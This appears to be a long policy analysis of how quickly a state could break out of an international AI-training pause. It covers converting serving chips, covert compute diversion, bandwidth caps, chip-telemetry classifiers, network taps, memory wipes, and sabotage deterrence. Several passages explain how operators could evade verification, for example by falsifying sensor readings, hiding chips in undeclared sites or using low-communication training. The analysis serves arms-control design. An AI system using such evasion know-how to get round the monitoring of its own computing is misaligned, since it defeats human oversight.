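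Adding the serving chips would shorten the run by only about a week, and the lab would have to cut off all its customers. Suppose the other 840,000 H100e took two weeks to convert and then ran at 80 percent of full speed. The run would already be 43 percent complete when they joined, and it would finish after about 25 days instead of 32. For a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP, the same conversion would shorten the time from 21 months to about a year. Serving capacity therefore matters most to a party that wants to go well beyond the present frontier, or to one whose research clusters the agreement has closed.

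The Chinese government would have a similar number of chips in less convenient places. Twenty-five sites the size of Horinger, with a combined effective training power of just over 1 million H100e, would take about 28 days to perform 10^27 FLOP, or 35 days if power limits slowed them by a fifth. Setup would add two weeks to three months, for a total of between six weeks and four months. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about how long it would take to get dozens of sites working together, which nobody has tried at this scale.

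The American government could in principle command many more chips. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers a single training run that draws 7.4 GW and concludes that chips would be a tighter limit than electricity. Expanding the planned site in Abilene to 7.4 GW would take about 2 percent of Texas's generating capacity, and doing the same at Homer City would take about 6 percent of Pennsylvania's. That much power could run enough GB200s to provide roughly 9 million H100e, which could perform 2 × 10^28 operations in about two months. This would require most of the chips in the country at the end of 2025, so the scenario is better read as an upper bound.

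### Secret conversion

A secret project can use only the chips it can divert without anyone noticing. The best-known estimate of how much it could divert comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026). In this scenario, which the group recommends but does not predict, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In a supplement on covert projects, one team member estimates that a competently run Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity.

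The team combined a model of secret sites with a model of AI progress. Its median estimate for the share of world computing that escapes monitoring is 0.5 percent, and its 80 percent range starts at 0.1 percent. The team thinks an American project could probably divert a similar share, though it has studied that case less closely. A Chinese project in the scenario, built under a hydroelectric dam, has about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25 percent of the 200 million the scenario assumes for the start of 2029.

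Half a percent of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 is 100,000. The figure falls to 80,000 if only the 16 million given in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* were working. A project with 100,000 H100e and a usable share of 70 to 100 percent would need 292 to 418 days for a run of 10^27 FLOP. Adding two weeks to three months for setup gives a breakout time of 10 to 17 months. Building a hidden hall for the chips would add at least four months, unless the party had built it before deciding to break the agreement.

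No past case can confirm the covert estimate of 0.5 percent, but we can compare it with chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of chips smuggled into China through 2025 that equals 3.3 percent of the world stock, more than six times the covert estimate. Even the low end of its range, 290,000 H100e, is almost three times the covert estimate. Diverting 0.5 percent is therefore well within what smugglers have already managed under export controls.

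The comparison is limited because the smugglers had to deceive only American sellers and officials, not inspectors inside China, and the chips did not all end up with one owner. A secret project would need about 5 percent of the national stock under one command, which is more than the whole Horinger campus and would draw 100 to 200 MW depending on the chips. The project could spread those chips across several smaller sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that the many data centers below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power, and some are too obscure for its researchers to find. For an agreement signed before anyone has located the smuggled chips, 0.5 percent looks plausible but could easily be too low by a factor of two or three.

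Leaving a fixed percentage of chips unmonitored also becomes more dangerous as the total stock grows. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and 2.6-fold over the latest year. At those rates, half a percent of the stock would rise from 100,000 H100e to between 260,000 and 330,000 in a year, and a run of 10^27 FLOP on those chips would take three to four months instead of almost ten.

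Some readers of *AI 2040* have questioned how slowly its secret project advances. By the formula, 500,000 H100e could finish a 10^27 FLOP run in 58 days. Yet one reader calculated that the project would not reach superintelligence until around 2044, although the open race was about a year away from it when the pause began. The authors replied that computing power drives progress and that the project has very little of it. In their scenario, open AI research uses about 100 million H100e, 200 times as many as the secret project.

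Fifty-eight days is the time needed to repeat a training run whose method is known, while the other figure includes all the research needed to build something new. If progress were strictly proportional to computing power, a year's work at the frontier would take the secret project 200 years, so the scenario already assumes a great deal of help from better algorithms. One author concedes that 100,000 GPUs would give a secret project little advantage while monitored projects continue to advance, but might give it a real one after a complete shutdown.

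One author worries more about an open collapse of the agreement than about a covert project, and puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the agreement, or is on track to, at about 20 percent. A co-author puts the chance that the agreement breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50 percent. Neither estimate is based on a record of similar agreements.

### Research before the final run

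The formula counts only one training run, but developers also train many smaller models to test ideas, generate synthetic data, and start large runs that never lead to a released model. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with total spending on research computing at three companies. For the two Chinese companies, they took the total from stock-market filings, estimated the operations used to train each released model, and converted those into dollars using assumed rental prices and utilization. They matched each period's spending with models released a quarter later. The figures for the third company, OpenAI, come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate made in a similar way.

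| Company | Spending on research computing | Share for final runs | Total spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

If a party had to repeat all this research, it would need 4 to 10 times as much chip time. A secret project with 100,000 H100e would then need 3.5 to 8 years to produce a 10^27 FLOP model, and an open project with 850,000 H100e would need 5 to 12 months.

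Denain and Wu caution that their shares measure spending, not operations, and that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. This matters less for estimating breakout time, because the formula uses how long a company occupies its chips. Spending is a fair measure of that, since a rented chip costs about the same per hour whether it is busy or waiting.

The share for MiniMax is the least certain. About 40 percent of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to about 12 percent, close to the other two. That figure is probably too low, because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo.

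A party that breaks out might not need most of this research. A lab that had finished its experiments before a ban could start the final run at once with a tested recipe. Followers can also learn from publications and rumors, train on the output of stronger models, or benefit from knowing that something works. MiniMax, with its higher share for final runs, fits this pattern. Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Z.ai was also behind the frontier, but its share is close to OpenAI's. Data from three companies is thin evidence that followers need less research compute.

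Skipping the experiments is risky. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that developers spend heavily on tests to be sure of a method before committing to a long and costly run. Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements other labs had made. A party that started a run of 10^27 FLOP without such tests might also produce a model no stronger than those already in use.

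The party could shorten the work much more by keeping the weights of a frontier model and continuing to train it, mainly with reinforcement learning. If this took a tenth of the original computing, or 10^26 FLOP, 100,000 H100e at 10 percent utilization would need 117 days, and 850,000 would need two weeks. The tenth is only an illustration, because the amount of further training that would produce a dangerous gain is unknown. A secret project would most likely take this route, because it avoids both pretraining and many of the experiments. The MIRI draft sets a stricter limit for older models, 10^23 FLOP, to prevent this.

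### Better algorithms and the decision to wait

The threefold yearly fall in the computing needed for a given capability is a central estimate, and Epoch AI gives a range from twofold to sixfold. After two years at the central rate, a party could match what 10^27 FLOP achieves today with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and 100,000 H100e would need 32 days instead of 292. They would need 73 days if the yearly fall were twofold and 8 days if it were sixfold.

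Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. A discovery of similar size during a ban would shorten the same 292-day run to 41 days, and other governments might not know about it.

This progress gives a party a reason to delay. Suppose better methods cut the running time by a factor of G each year. If a run would take T years when started today, starting it a day later shortens it by T × ln(G) days, where ln is the natural logarithm. When T is greater than 1/ln(G), the run shortens by more than a day, so it finishes sooner if the party waits. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold, G is 4.05 and the limit is 8.6 months, which is Epoch AI's estimate for the longest run worth starting.

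A secret project probably could not replace its chips every year, so only its algorithms would improve. The longest training run worth doing would then be about 11 months, and the project would do best to start a ten-month run immediately. If an effective ban on research slowed algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year, that limit would rise to two and a half years. Such a ban removes the benefit of waiting, but it also keeps the amount of computation needed from falling, and this second effect is much larger over a long agreement.

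The same reasoning weakens the protection from allowing only small groups of chips. Sixteen H100e take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. With threefold progress a year, their owner could wait about 19 months, train for 11, and have an equally capable model after two and a half years. The run would use only 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the draft's threshold for an outright ban, though still far above the level that requires approval.

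How much of this progress would reach a secret project depends on how much research the agreement makes public. *AI 2040* recommends publishing almost all of it, so that governments and outside experts can judge whether a new model is safe. One author estimates that a secret project could then use about 38 percent of the progress made elsewhere, compared with 7 percent under strict secrecy. *AI 2040* accepts this drawback because it intends most permitted progress to come from larger monitored training runs, which are harder to copy than ideas. This reasoning holds only if regulators can keep algorithmic progress slow, and regulators have less control over algorithmic progress than over chips.

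### Which input changes the answer most

The table shows how much the time on the chips changes between the two ends of each range, with everything else held constant.

| Input | Range | Ratio of longest to shortest time |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 10^24 to 2 × 10^28 FLOP | 20,000 |
| Chips | 100,000 to 3.4 million H100e | 34 |
| Two years of better algorithms | None, or two- to sixfold a year | 4 to 36 |
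| Research before the final run | None, or as much as OpenAI in 2024 | 10 |
| Utilization | 10–50% | 5 |
| Speed per chip | 16-bit or 8-bit | Up to 2 |
| Usable share | 50–100% | 2 |

Engineering limits are among the factors that least affect how long a breakout would take. Poor network links, tight power supplies and mixed chips together might make a training run several times longer, but the number of chips and the choice of target can change its length far more. An agreement that relied on serving sites being badly suited to training would delay a breakout by weeks or months, and a party could make up that time by converting more chips.

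Setup time is missing from the table because it adds a fixed delay instead of multiplying the other factors. It matters more for larger fleets, which finish training sooner. If setup takes three months, it lasts as long as a 10^27 FLOP training run on about 325,000 H100e. A party with fewer chips spends most of the breakout time training, so removing chips is the most effective way to delay it. With 3.4 million H100e, training takes nine days, and setup accounts for almost all of the breakout time.

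The length of a breakout depends most on the training compute target, and no FLOP figure is generally accepted as the mark of a dangerous model. With 100,000 H100e, a party would pass the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in three days. The rescinded American diffusion framework set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, as Kumar and Manning (2025) note in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, and the same party would pass that in 29 days. Neither the EU nor the US presented its threshold as the point where a model becomes dangerous.

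Scher and colleagues set their limit low because, they say, nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. Barnett and Scher list how long an actor would need to reach a particular level of capability among the open research questions. The formula can show how soon a party could repeat the largest run of 2026, but for superintelligence the compute required has to be guessed, and a tenfold error in that guess makes the estimated training time wrong by the same factor.

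## Bandwidth limits and monitoring of chip use

Negotiators who want to keep inference chips running can guard against conversion by making the chips worse at training, which adds time to a breakout, or by letting inspectors monitor them, which gives the other parties warning. The value of a warning depends on how fast the party could train. A lab with 900,000 H100e needs about 32 days for a run of 10^27 FLOP, so inspectors who check its records once a month might discover the breach only after the run has ended. A secret project with 100,000 H100e needs 10 to 17 months, so monthly checks would leave the other parties at least nine months to respond, if the inspectors know about the chips.

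### Removing the back-end network and capping traffic

Training needs far more traffic between racks than serving does, so an agreement could require operators to unplug the back-end network. Serving can continue if each copy of the model fits in one rack, or in a small group of racks that stay linked. Inspectors can check visually that the cables are unplugged. An operator could hardly reconnect them unnoticed, because a full-speed network for 100,000 chips has about 300,000 cables.

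Unplugging the back-end network achieves little if the front-end links are fast. A GB200 rack's front-end ports alone could send the 1.34-terabyte gradient of the 671-billion-weight model in 1.5 seconds. The agreement would therefore also have to cap traffic on the remaining links. Proposed caps differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Clymer considers limits of about 100 kilobytes per second for each rack in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose 1 megabyte per second between nodes. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from Lucid Computing, which develops verification technology, recommends 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) per second for a rack of 72 chips.

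| Proposal | Cap | Time to send 1.34 terabytes once |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer | 100 kilobytes/s | 155 days |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 1 megabyte/s | 15.5 days |
| Lucid Computing | 125 megabytes/s | 3 hours |

The caps differ mainly because they must let through different traffic. Lucid Computing estimates that a busy rack takes in at most 6 megabytes per second of text, but up to 60 if users send many images, and it doubles that figure to be safe.

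All three caps would cripple ordinary training, but their effect on low-communication training varies much more. With DiLoCo, the 671-billion-weight model would normally merge every 83 minutes. Under the 1-megabyte cap, each merge would take 15.5 days and training would slow about 270-fold, so a 32-day run would take 24 years. Under the 125-megabyte cap, training would slow about threefold, and the same run would take a little over three months. Compression would reduce both delays, but nobody has measured by how much at frontier scale.

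Lucid Computing therefore combines the cap with other restrictions. Its design divides a data center into pods, each just large enough to serve today's biggest models, and a router sends every request to a randomly chosen pod. The pods cannot contact each other directly. Lucid Computing estimates that training a model with 60 trillion weights, ten times its guess at the size of current frontier models, would take at least 350 times as many chip-hours under these restrictions. A run that 440 racks could otherwise finish in three months would take almost 90 years.

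That estimate comes from an analysis by an AI research tool, and nobody has yet built the system or tried to defeat it. The estimate also depends on the bandwidth cap, and at 10 gigabits per second the factor would fall from 350 to 35. Lucid Computing concedes that the design offers weaker protection against training models no larger than today's, which is consistent with the threefold slowdown calculated above. The design would also be inconvenient for AI companies, because web searches, code execution and other tools would have to run outside the pods.

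Bandwidth caps slow a party only while it leaves them in place. A party that openly broke the agreement could switch off a software limit within hours, but restoring a large site's back-end network would take one to four months. That delay would be a large part of the breakout time for a fleet that can finish training in days or weeks.

### A test on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tested a traffic limit on real hardware. They rented two nodes from Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100 chips, and connected them by a single 100-gigabit link. A small program on each node counted the data passing between the nodes. For training, they used Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, and a smaller model that uses only part of its weights for each token. For inference, they generated text, images and short videos.

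| Work | Traffic between the nodes |
|---|---|
| Training | About 1 to 3 gigabytes/s on average |
| Text generation | About 10 kilobytes/s on average |
| Image generation, one request every two seconds | Peaks near 700 kilobytes/s |
| Video generation | Below 1 megabyte/s, with long pauses between bursts |

Training produced at least 100,000 times as much traffic as text generation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin concluded that a hard limit of 1 megabyte per second would let all the inference jobs run but keep the training jobs from finishing in a reasonable time. As a softer alternative, they suggested an alarm that goes off when a node sends more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. When they trained the 8-billion-weight model with DiLoCo, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but bursts still reached 150 to 200 megabytes per second and set off the alarm.

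The margin is much smaller for images than for text. Peaks of 700 kilobytes per second at one image every two seconds imply about 1.4 megabytes per image. The limit would therefore allow fewer than one such image per second, while a rack of 72 newer chips could generate far more. A single cap for all services would either restrict image generation or leave text servers with much spare bandwidth.

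Loading a model also exceeds the limit, even at an honest operator. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, or sending approved weights through a server that the inspectors control. Their own list of weaknesses is long:

- The software runs on the operator's machines, so the operator could falsify the measurements.
- The limit may not stop reinforcement learning or methods that train only a small part of a model's weights.
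- Better low-communication methods could eventually bring training traffic below the limit.
- Data could leave through channels that nobody monitors.
- The limit cannot show which model is running, and it does not prevent training inside a single group of chips.
- Engineers must adapt the system to each site's network.

The test was also far from realistic. It used four chips and small models, took a reading only every 15 seconds, and left out techniques that production systems use to serve many users efficiently, some of which create much more traffic. The result supports the basic idea but is little help in choosing a cap for a commercial data center.

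Traffic caps do not stop training inside a single group of chips, and how much this matters depends on the size of the training run. A GB200 rack equals about 180 H100e, so at 40 percent utilization it could pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in just over five months without exchanging data with another rack. Reaching 10^27 FLOP would take it about 440 years. Traffic caps can therefore help prevent a frontier run, but they cannot enforce a threshold as low as the draft's.

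### Reading the chips' own sensors

Nvidia's chips continuously report their power draw, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Inspectors can use these readings to tell training from inference without seeing a company's models or its customers' data. In the most thorough test so far, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings once per second during 1,404 runs, of which 867 were training, 352 inference and 185 other work such as scientific simulation and video processing. They used the recordings to build a classifier that decides whether a chip is training a model.

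Across nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, the classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time. It did almost as well with 5 seconds of readings as with 30. It also recognised ordinary training on GPU models that Rahman and Tajdari had left out when they built it, so inspectors might not need a new version for every new chip. The method has a sound physical basis because the backward pass in training takes extra computation and therefore extra energy.

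Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier against an operator trying to deceive it, the kind of test that Ansari had found missing. They ran five rounds and improved the classifier each time. Its accuracy falls against an adversary who knows how it works. Training on several chips was easier to detect than training on one, which is encouraging because a prohibited run would need thousands. But the largest tests used eight chips in one machine, so they don't show how well the method would work across a data center.

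False alarms may be a bigger practical problem than the classifier's headline accuracy suggests. It wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the recordings of workloads other than training. In a fleet of 100,000 chips that only served users, that rate would produce about 3,000 false alarms at any moment. Inspectors would have to look for groups of chips that stay flagged for hours or days. They could also raise the threshold for an alarm, but would then miss more real training. Even if detection took several days, they could still discover a 32-day run with most of a month left.

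All of this assumes that the readings have not been falsified. Rahman and Tajdari say a working system would need protection against tampering where the chip produces its readings, secure signatures on the data it sends, and proof that the monitoring software is the approved version. A cloud company monitoring its tenants already controls much of this system, but a foreign inspector monitoring the cloud company does not.

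Sensors outside the chip offer a partial remedy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using power meters and similar devices to estimate how much work a data center has done. Inspectors would then check whether the operator's declared jobs add up to that total. This could expose a large amount of undeclared work, but a small amount might fall within the estimate's margin of error.

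### Network taps and recomputation

Neither traffic volumes nor power readings show which model a chip is running. To find out, inspectors could record what enters and leaves a group of chips and later repeat some of the calculations. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, describes how this could work:

1. A network tap copies all traffic that crosses the boundary of a group of chips. It calculates a hash of each piece of data, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.
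2. The inspectors receive only the hashes, which do not reveal the contents. The operator keeps the data itself.
3. The inspectors later choose hashes at random, and the operator must enter the matching data into a secure set of computers on its own site.
4. Those computers check that the data match the hashes and rerun the declared model on the recorded input. The result should be the same as the recorded output.
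5. Only a short verdict leaves the site.

If the chips had been training, or running an unapproved model, the recorded output should not match. This would address part of the reinforcement learning problem, because a model that changes after every update would not be on the approved list. It would not by itself show whether an approved model's answers were for a customer or for a future training run. Cankaya suggests that software on the secure computers could also screen the content for forbidden uses, but screening requires judgement as well as calculation.

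Inspectors can limit their work by checking a random sample of records, because a party that wants to stay hidden must avoid being caught even once. If a share p of the records is false and inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 300 checks, they have a 95 percent chance of catching an operator who falsifies 1 percent of its records. For the same chance of catching one who falsifies 0.1 percent, they need about 3,000 checks. The number of checks does not depend on the size of the fleet.

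How much warning this gives depends on how often the inspectors take samples and how long they need to explain a mismatch. Hardware errors and software bugs can also cause a mismatch, so a failed check does not prove cheating. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how to investigate such cases. Each week of investigation shortens the response window by a week.

Recomputation must also reproduce the original result exactly. Small differences in the order of arithmetic can change a model's output, so operators would have to record details such as the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chip processed together. Cankaya argues that they can do this without slowing their service.

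The harder problem is finding devices that both sides can trust. The tap and the secure computers handle secret weights and customers' data, so the operator cannot let inspectors install devices that might leak them. Nor can the inspectors rely on devices from the operator. Cankaya proposes using at least three independent sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party, and releasing a verdict only if all of them agree. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) applies a similar principle in a design for the tap.

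A tap on the links between racks also misses the traffic inside each rack, as Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. His system therefore needs guards, cameras and physical inspections to make sure that no other links exist.

### Memory wipes

Anyone training a model in secret would have to store the partly trained model, so inspectors could require operators to erase all memory at intervals and reload only approved models. This would do more to slow a violation than to reveal it, because the violator would lose its training progress with each erasure.

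An operator could claim to have erased a machine's memory without doing so. *Memory Wipes*, by Amodo Design, an engineering firm that works on verification hardware, describes a way to prove the erasure. Inspectors send a starting number, from which the machine must calculate enough data to fill its entire memory, overwriting everything already there. They then ask for the contents of random locations and allow so little time that the machine can answer only if it has stored the data.

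Amodo Design first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and erased more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory. It then measured how fast servers with H200 chips could do the calculations. Scaling up the results suggests that the method would take about 43 minutes on a GB200 tray without disks.

Disks take much longer to fill. A 1-terabyte disk with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second averaged about 160 and took an hour and 35 minutes. Extrapolating from this one disk, Amodo Design estimates that filling the 15 terabytes of disk storage in a GB200 system could take over 24 hours. Writing to several disks at once could shorten that time.

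The chips cannot serve users during a wipe, so one 43-minute wipe a day would take up 3 percent of a site's capacity, while one 24-hour wipe a week would take up 14 percent. Amodo Design is therefore considering data centers that keep storage separate from the computing trays. Some memory, such as the space that holds the drivers, would still not be erased, and network switches have their own memory.

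### Inspectors and insiders

Before any of these devices is ready, inspectors can provide some assurance by counting racks, looking for new cables and comparing a site with its declaration, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants. Inspectors would also have to protect the monitoring equipment. Cankaya assumes continuous surveillance of the taps' cabling and of everyone who enters the site, and random checks of individual components.

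Regular visits would be most useful for detecting slow physical changes, such as the installation of a new back-end network. They would be much less useful at a site already equipped for training, where the operator can switch workloads in minutes without changing how the racks look.

Employees may notice signs of a conversion that a visitor cannot. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and staff interviews the options closest to ready because they need no new technology. A large conversion would involve network engineers, data-center technicians and training specialists, any of whom could report it. But a small secret project could choose its staff for loyalty, and a government could threaten anyone who talked. Planners also can't know how much warning they would get, since a report might come before the first chip is switched over, months later or never.

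*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) similarly expects that governments could set up such programs comparatively quickly, but considers them too unreliable to support an agreement alone. National intelligence agencies are another source of information, and probably the main one for hidden sites. Taps, bandwidth caps and chip readings work only on chips that inspectors know about, so better monitoring of declared data centers would give a cheating party more reason to use undeclared ones.

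### How soon verification could work

Harack and colleagues, a group of 27 led from Oxford University, give the most prominent optimistic forecast. In July 2025 they judged that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on what data centers compute, but that doing so appeared possible "within a few years if serious efforts are made". They think devices outside the chips, such as taps, might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install, while chips with new security features would need several years to make up a meaningful part of the world's stock.

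They assume conditions that make verification hard: developers can train across many small data centers with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, and militaries and intelligence agencies use the same kind of chips for secret work. Their forecast still depends on governments wanting verification enough to pay for it and to let rivals inspect sensitive sites.

Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the technology, although Miles Brundage worked on both reports. They outline a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but warn that states could probably get around the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress. A plausible design still needs a lot of work before it becomes a device that can withstand years of attack, especially by a government.

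Secrecy may be the hardest obstacle. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states can both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Rerunning a language model requires some of the most complex chips in existence, so he proposes comparing computers that each side trusts separately. Harack and colleagues propose running the checks in a neutral data center that the parties build and guard together, while Cankaya's default is a secure room at every monitored site. Neither arrangement exists yet. With a room at every site, no secret data has to travel, but each extra room is another place where data could leak.

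Clymer offers a shorter timetable. He thinks operators could securely remove back-end networks and install traffic limits with a year of preparation, and that recomputation is probably feasible in the same time. He was less sure about memory wipes. In his view, the simpler measures would hardly slow training at all, mainly because reinforcement learning needs so little communication. A delay of at least a year would require one of three stronger measures:

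- Memory wipes every few minutes.
- Recomputation that leaves less than 0.01 percent of the traffic unexplained.
- Proof that declared inference accounts for more than 95 percent of the computation or memory in use.

No prototype met any of these standards when Clymer wrote, though he later became more optimistic and expected some of them to reach the prototype stage within months. At 43 minutes, Amodo Design's memory wipe is still far from the standard. Clymer's one-year figure is also a guess about how long developers would need to invent better algorithms, and he excludes the case in which AI systems do most of that research.

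The practical work is moving slowly. Amodo Design graded the 17 strands of engineering that taps and recomputation require, in a status report relayed in *Fides*, which presents an open-source test version of a tap. It listed 4 as active, 6 as not started and 7 as not on track, and rated the outlook for memory wipes as uncertain. On that evidence, the present effort is not on course to finish within "a few years", though a well-funded program could.

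An agreement might have to start before the better monitoring tools are ready. The MIRI draft gives owners 120 days to bring their chips into monitored facilities. By then, operators could probably unplug cables, install simple traffic limits and admit inspectors at many sites, but reliable recomputation would take longer. Until it was ready, the parties would have to either accept weaker checks on the chips that serve users or enforce the draft's rule that chips must stay off if inspectors cannot verify their use.

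## What happens to the chips if a party withdraws openly

Monitoring can warn other countries that a party is breaking an agreement, but it does not remove any chips. A government that withdraws openly and sends the inspectors home keeps its data centers and can start training on chips that served the public the day before. The notice period in the MIRI draft helps only if the departing state honours it.

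The AI Futures Project estimates a roughly 50 percent chance of a breakdown or serious decline within ten years. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the more exact figure of 48 percent. Some arms control agreements have lasted much longer than others. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* notes that the START and New START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades before the last of them expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years.

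### Why a later breakout is faster

If companies keep buying chips during the restraint, each year of compliance shortens a later breakout. Suppose a party starts with 850,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), about half of OpenAI's fleet in late 2025, and its fleet grows 2.6-fold a year, the recent worldwide rate. The table shows how long a 10^27 FLOP training run would take that party at 16-bit speed and 40 percent utilization.

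| Years of restraint | Fleet (million H100e) | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 34 days |
| 1 | 2.2 | 13 days |
| 2 | 5.7 | 5 days |
| 3 | 14.9 | 2 days |

With two weeks of setup, the breakout time falls from 48 days to 16. The last training time may be too short, because extra chips stop helping beyond the critical batch size. But the party could choose a larger run instead. In 34 days, the year-three fleet could perform about 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP, nearly 18 times the largest training run of 2026.

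The stock of chips might grow more slowly than this under a ban on training. But any growth would shorten the breakout time, even if nobody found a better algorithm.

### Gathering the chips and disabling them

The MIRI draft requires chips to be gathered in declared facilities, partly so that other parties could disable them. If a country spreads its chips over too many sites to monitor, the agreement's technical body can require it to concentrate them further. Scher and colleagues expect the prospect of losing the chips to deter a breakout.

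The draft also lets its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, cap the number of AI chips made each year. The cap would allow for replacements and modest growth. It would have to be set in computing power rather than number of chips, because replacing every H100 with a GB200 would raise capacity 2.5-fold with the same number of chips.

Against most countries, the coalition could start with diplomacy and sanctions, then disrupt the project. The draft is much weaker against its two leading members, the United States and China. It allows for switches that would let the council turn off chips remotely, but the council acts by consensus, so either country could veto the shutdown of its own chips. The other would then have to act alone, perhaps with a cyberattack or a strike on the territory of a nuclear power, and would have a reason to act before the training run finished.

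### Sabotage as a deterrent

The doctrine of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which dates from March 2025, relies on such attacks from the start. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and this expectation is supposed to deter it. The doctrine's proponents recommend that states announce in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and give rivals some view of what happens inside them.

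Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which countries deter each other by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects, costs little in peacetime because every chip stays in service. It is politically attractive because it needs no treaty, so each country can adopt it alone. But it is poorly suited to stopping conversion, because an attacker would have to identify which of many data centers had switched from serving models to training them and disable enough of them within weeks. A cyberattack might interrupt a training run without destroying any chips, and the owner could restart from a saved copy of the model. Missiles would do more lasting damage but could start a war.

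The pressure to strike first is also high, because an attack is most useful before the rival has a stronger model. *To MAIM or not to MAIM* argues that the AI race already increases this incentive and calls the MAIM doctrine unrealistic. It proposes making AI systems harder to disable, which would reduce the temptation to attack but also protect a party that was breaking out of the agreement.

Barnett and Scher ask whether countries could jointly set up the means of sabotage, in an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers". The AI Futures Project has since worked out a detailed answer.

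### Plan A's exposed data centers

Plan A, the agreement described in *AI 2040*, restricts research on algorithms but lets computing power grow. When it came out in July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted Larsen, a co-author, as saying that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, gave two reasons for letting computing power grow in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He said that a safer way of building AI might need ten times as much computing, which a growing stock could supply, and that governments can destroy chips if the deal fails but cannot make people forget an algorithm.

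To make destruction possible, the plan gives each side two holds over the other's new data centers:

- **Kill switches.** American chips stop working unless they keep receiving a coded message from China, and Chinese chips need one from the United States.
- **Foreign sites.** The United States builds in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China builds in Canada. If the deal collapsed and Chinese forces moved in, the American staff would presumably wreck the chips to keep them from being captured.

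Plan A calls its arrangement mutually assured compute destruction, which Kokotajlo considers less dangerous than missiles aimed at data centers in Northern Virginia. Each side also keeps a reserve of chips the other cannot touch, in proportion to what the countries held before the deal. Tom Davidson gives the shares in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the most detailed critique of the scheme.

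| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computing power in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Reserves that survive destruction | 80% | 8% | 12% |

The scheme is meant to return both sides to their positions before the deal, but this does not prevent a breakout. A party with 1 percent of the scenario's 200 million H100e of early 2029 could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about 15 days. Unless the reserves were far smaller than the stock before the deal, destroying chips would undo the growth since the deal but leave the original problem in place.

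### If nobody destroys the chips

Davidson's main worry is that the added computing power would remain too. In Plan A, computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, roughly 100-fold in total, and by another factor of 100 by 2040. Davidson applies Plan A's estimate that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

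A reader commenting on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that some experiments take a week, however many chips are available. The paper's rule already allows for some delay of this kind, since 100 times the computing gives only a 25-fold speedup. But the rule assumes that the delays never get worse, which makes the figure for 2040 much less reliable than the one for 2033.

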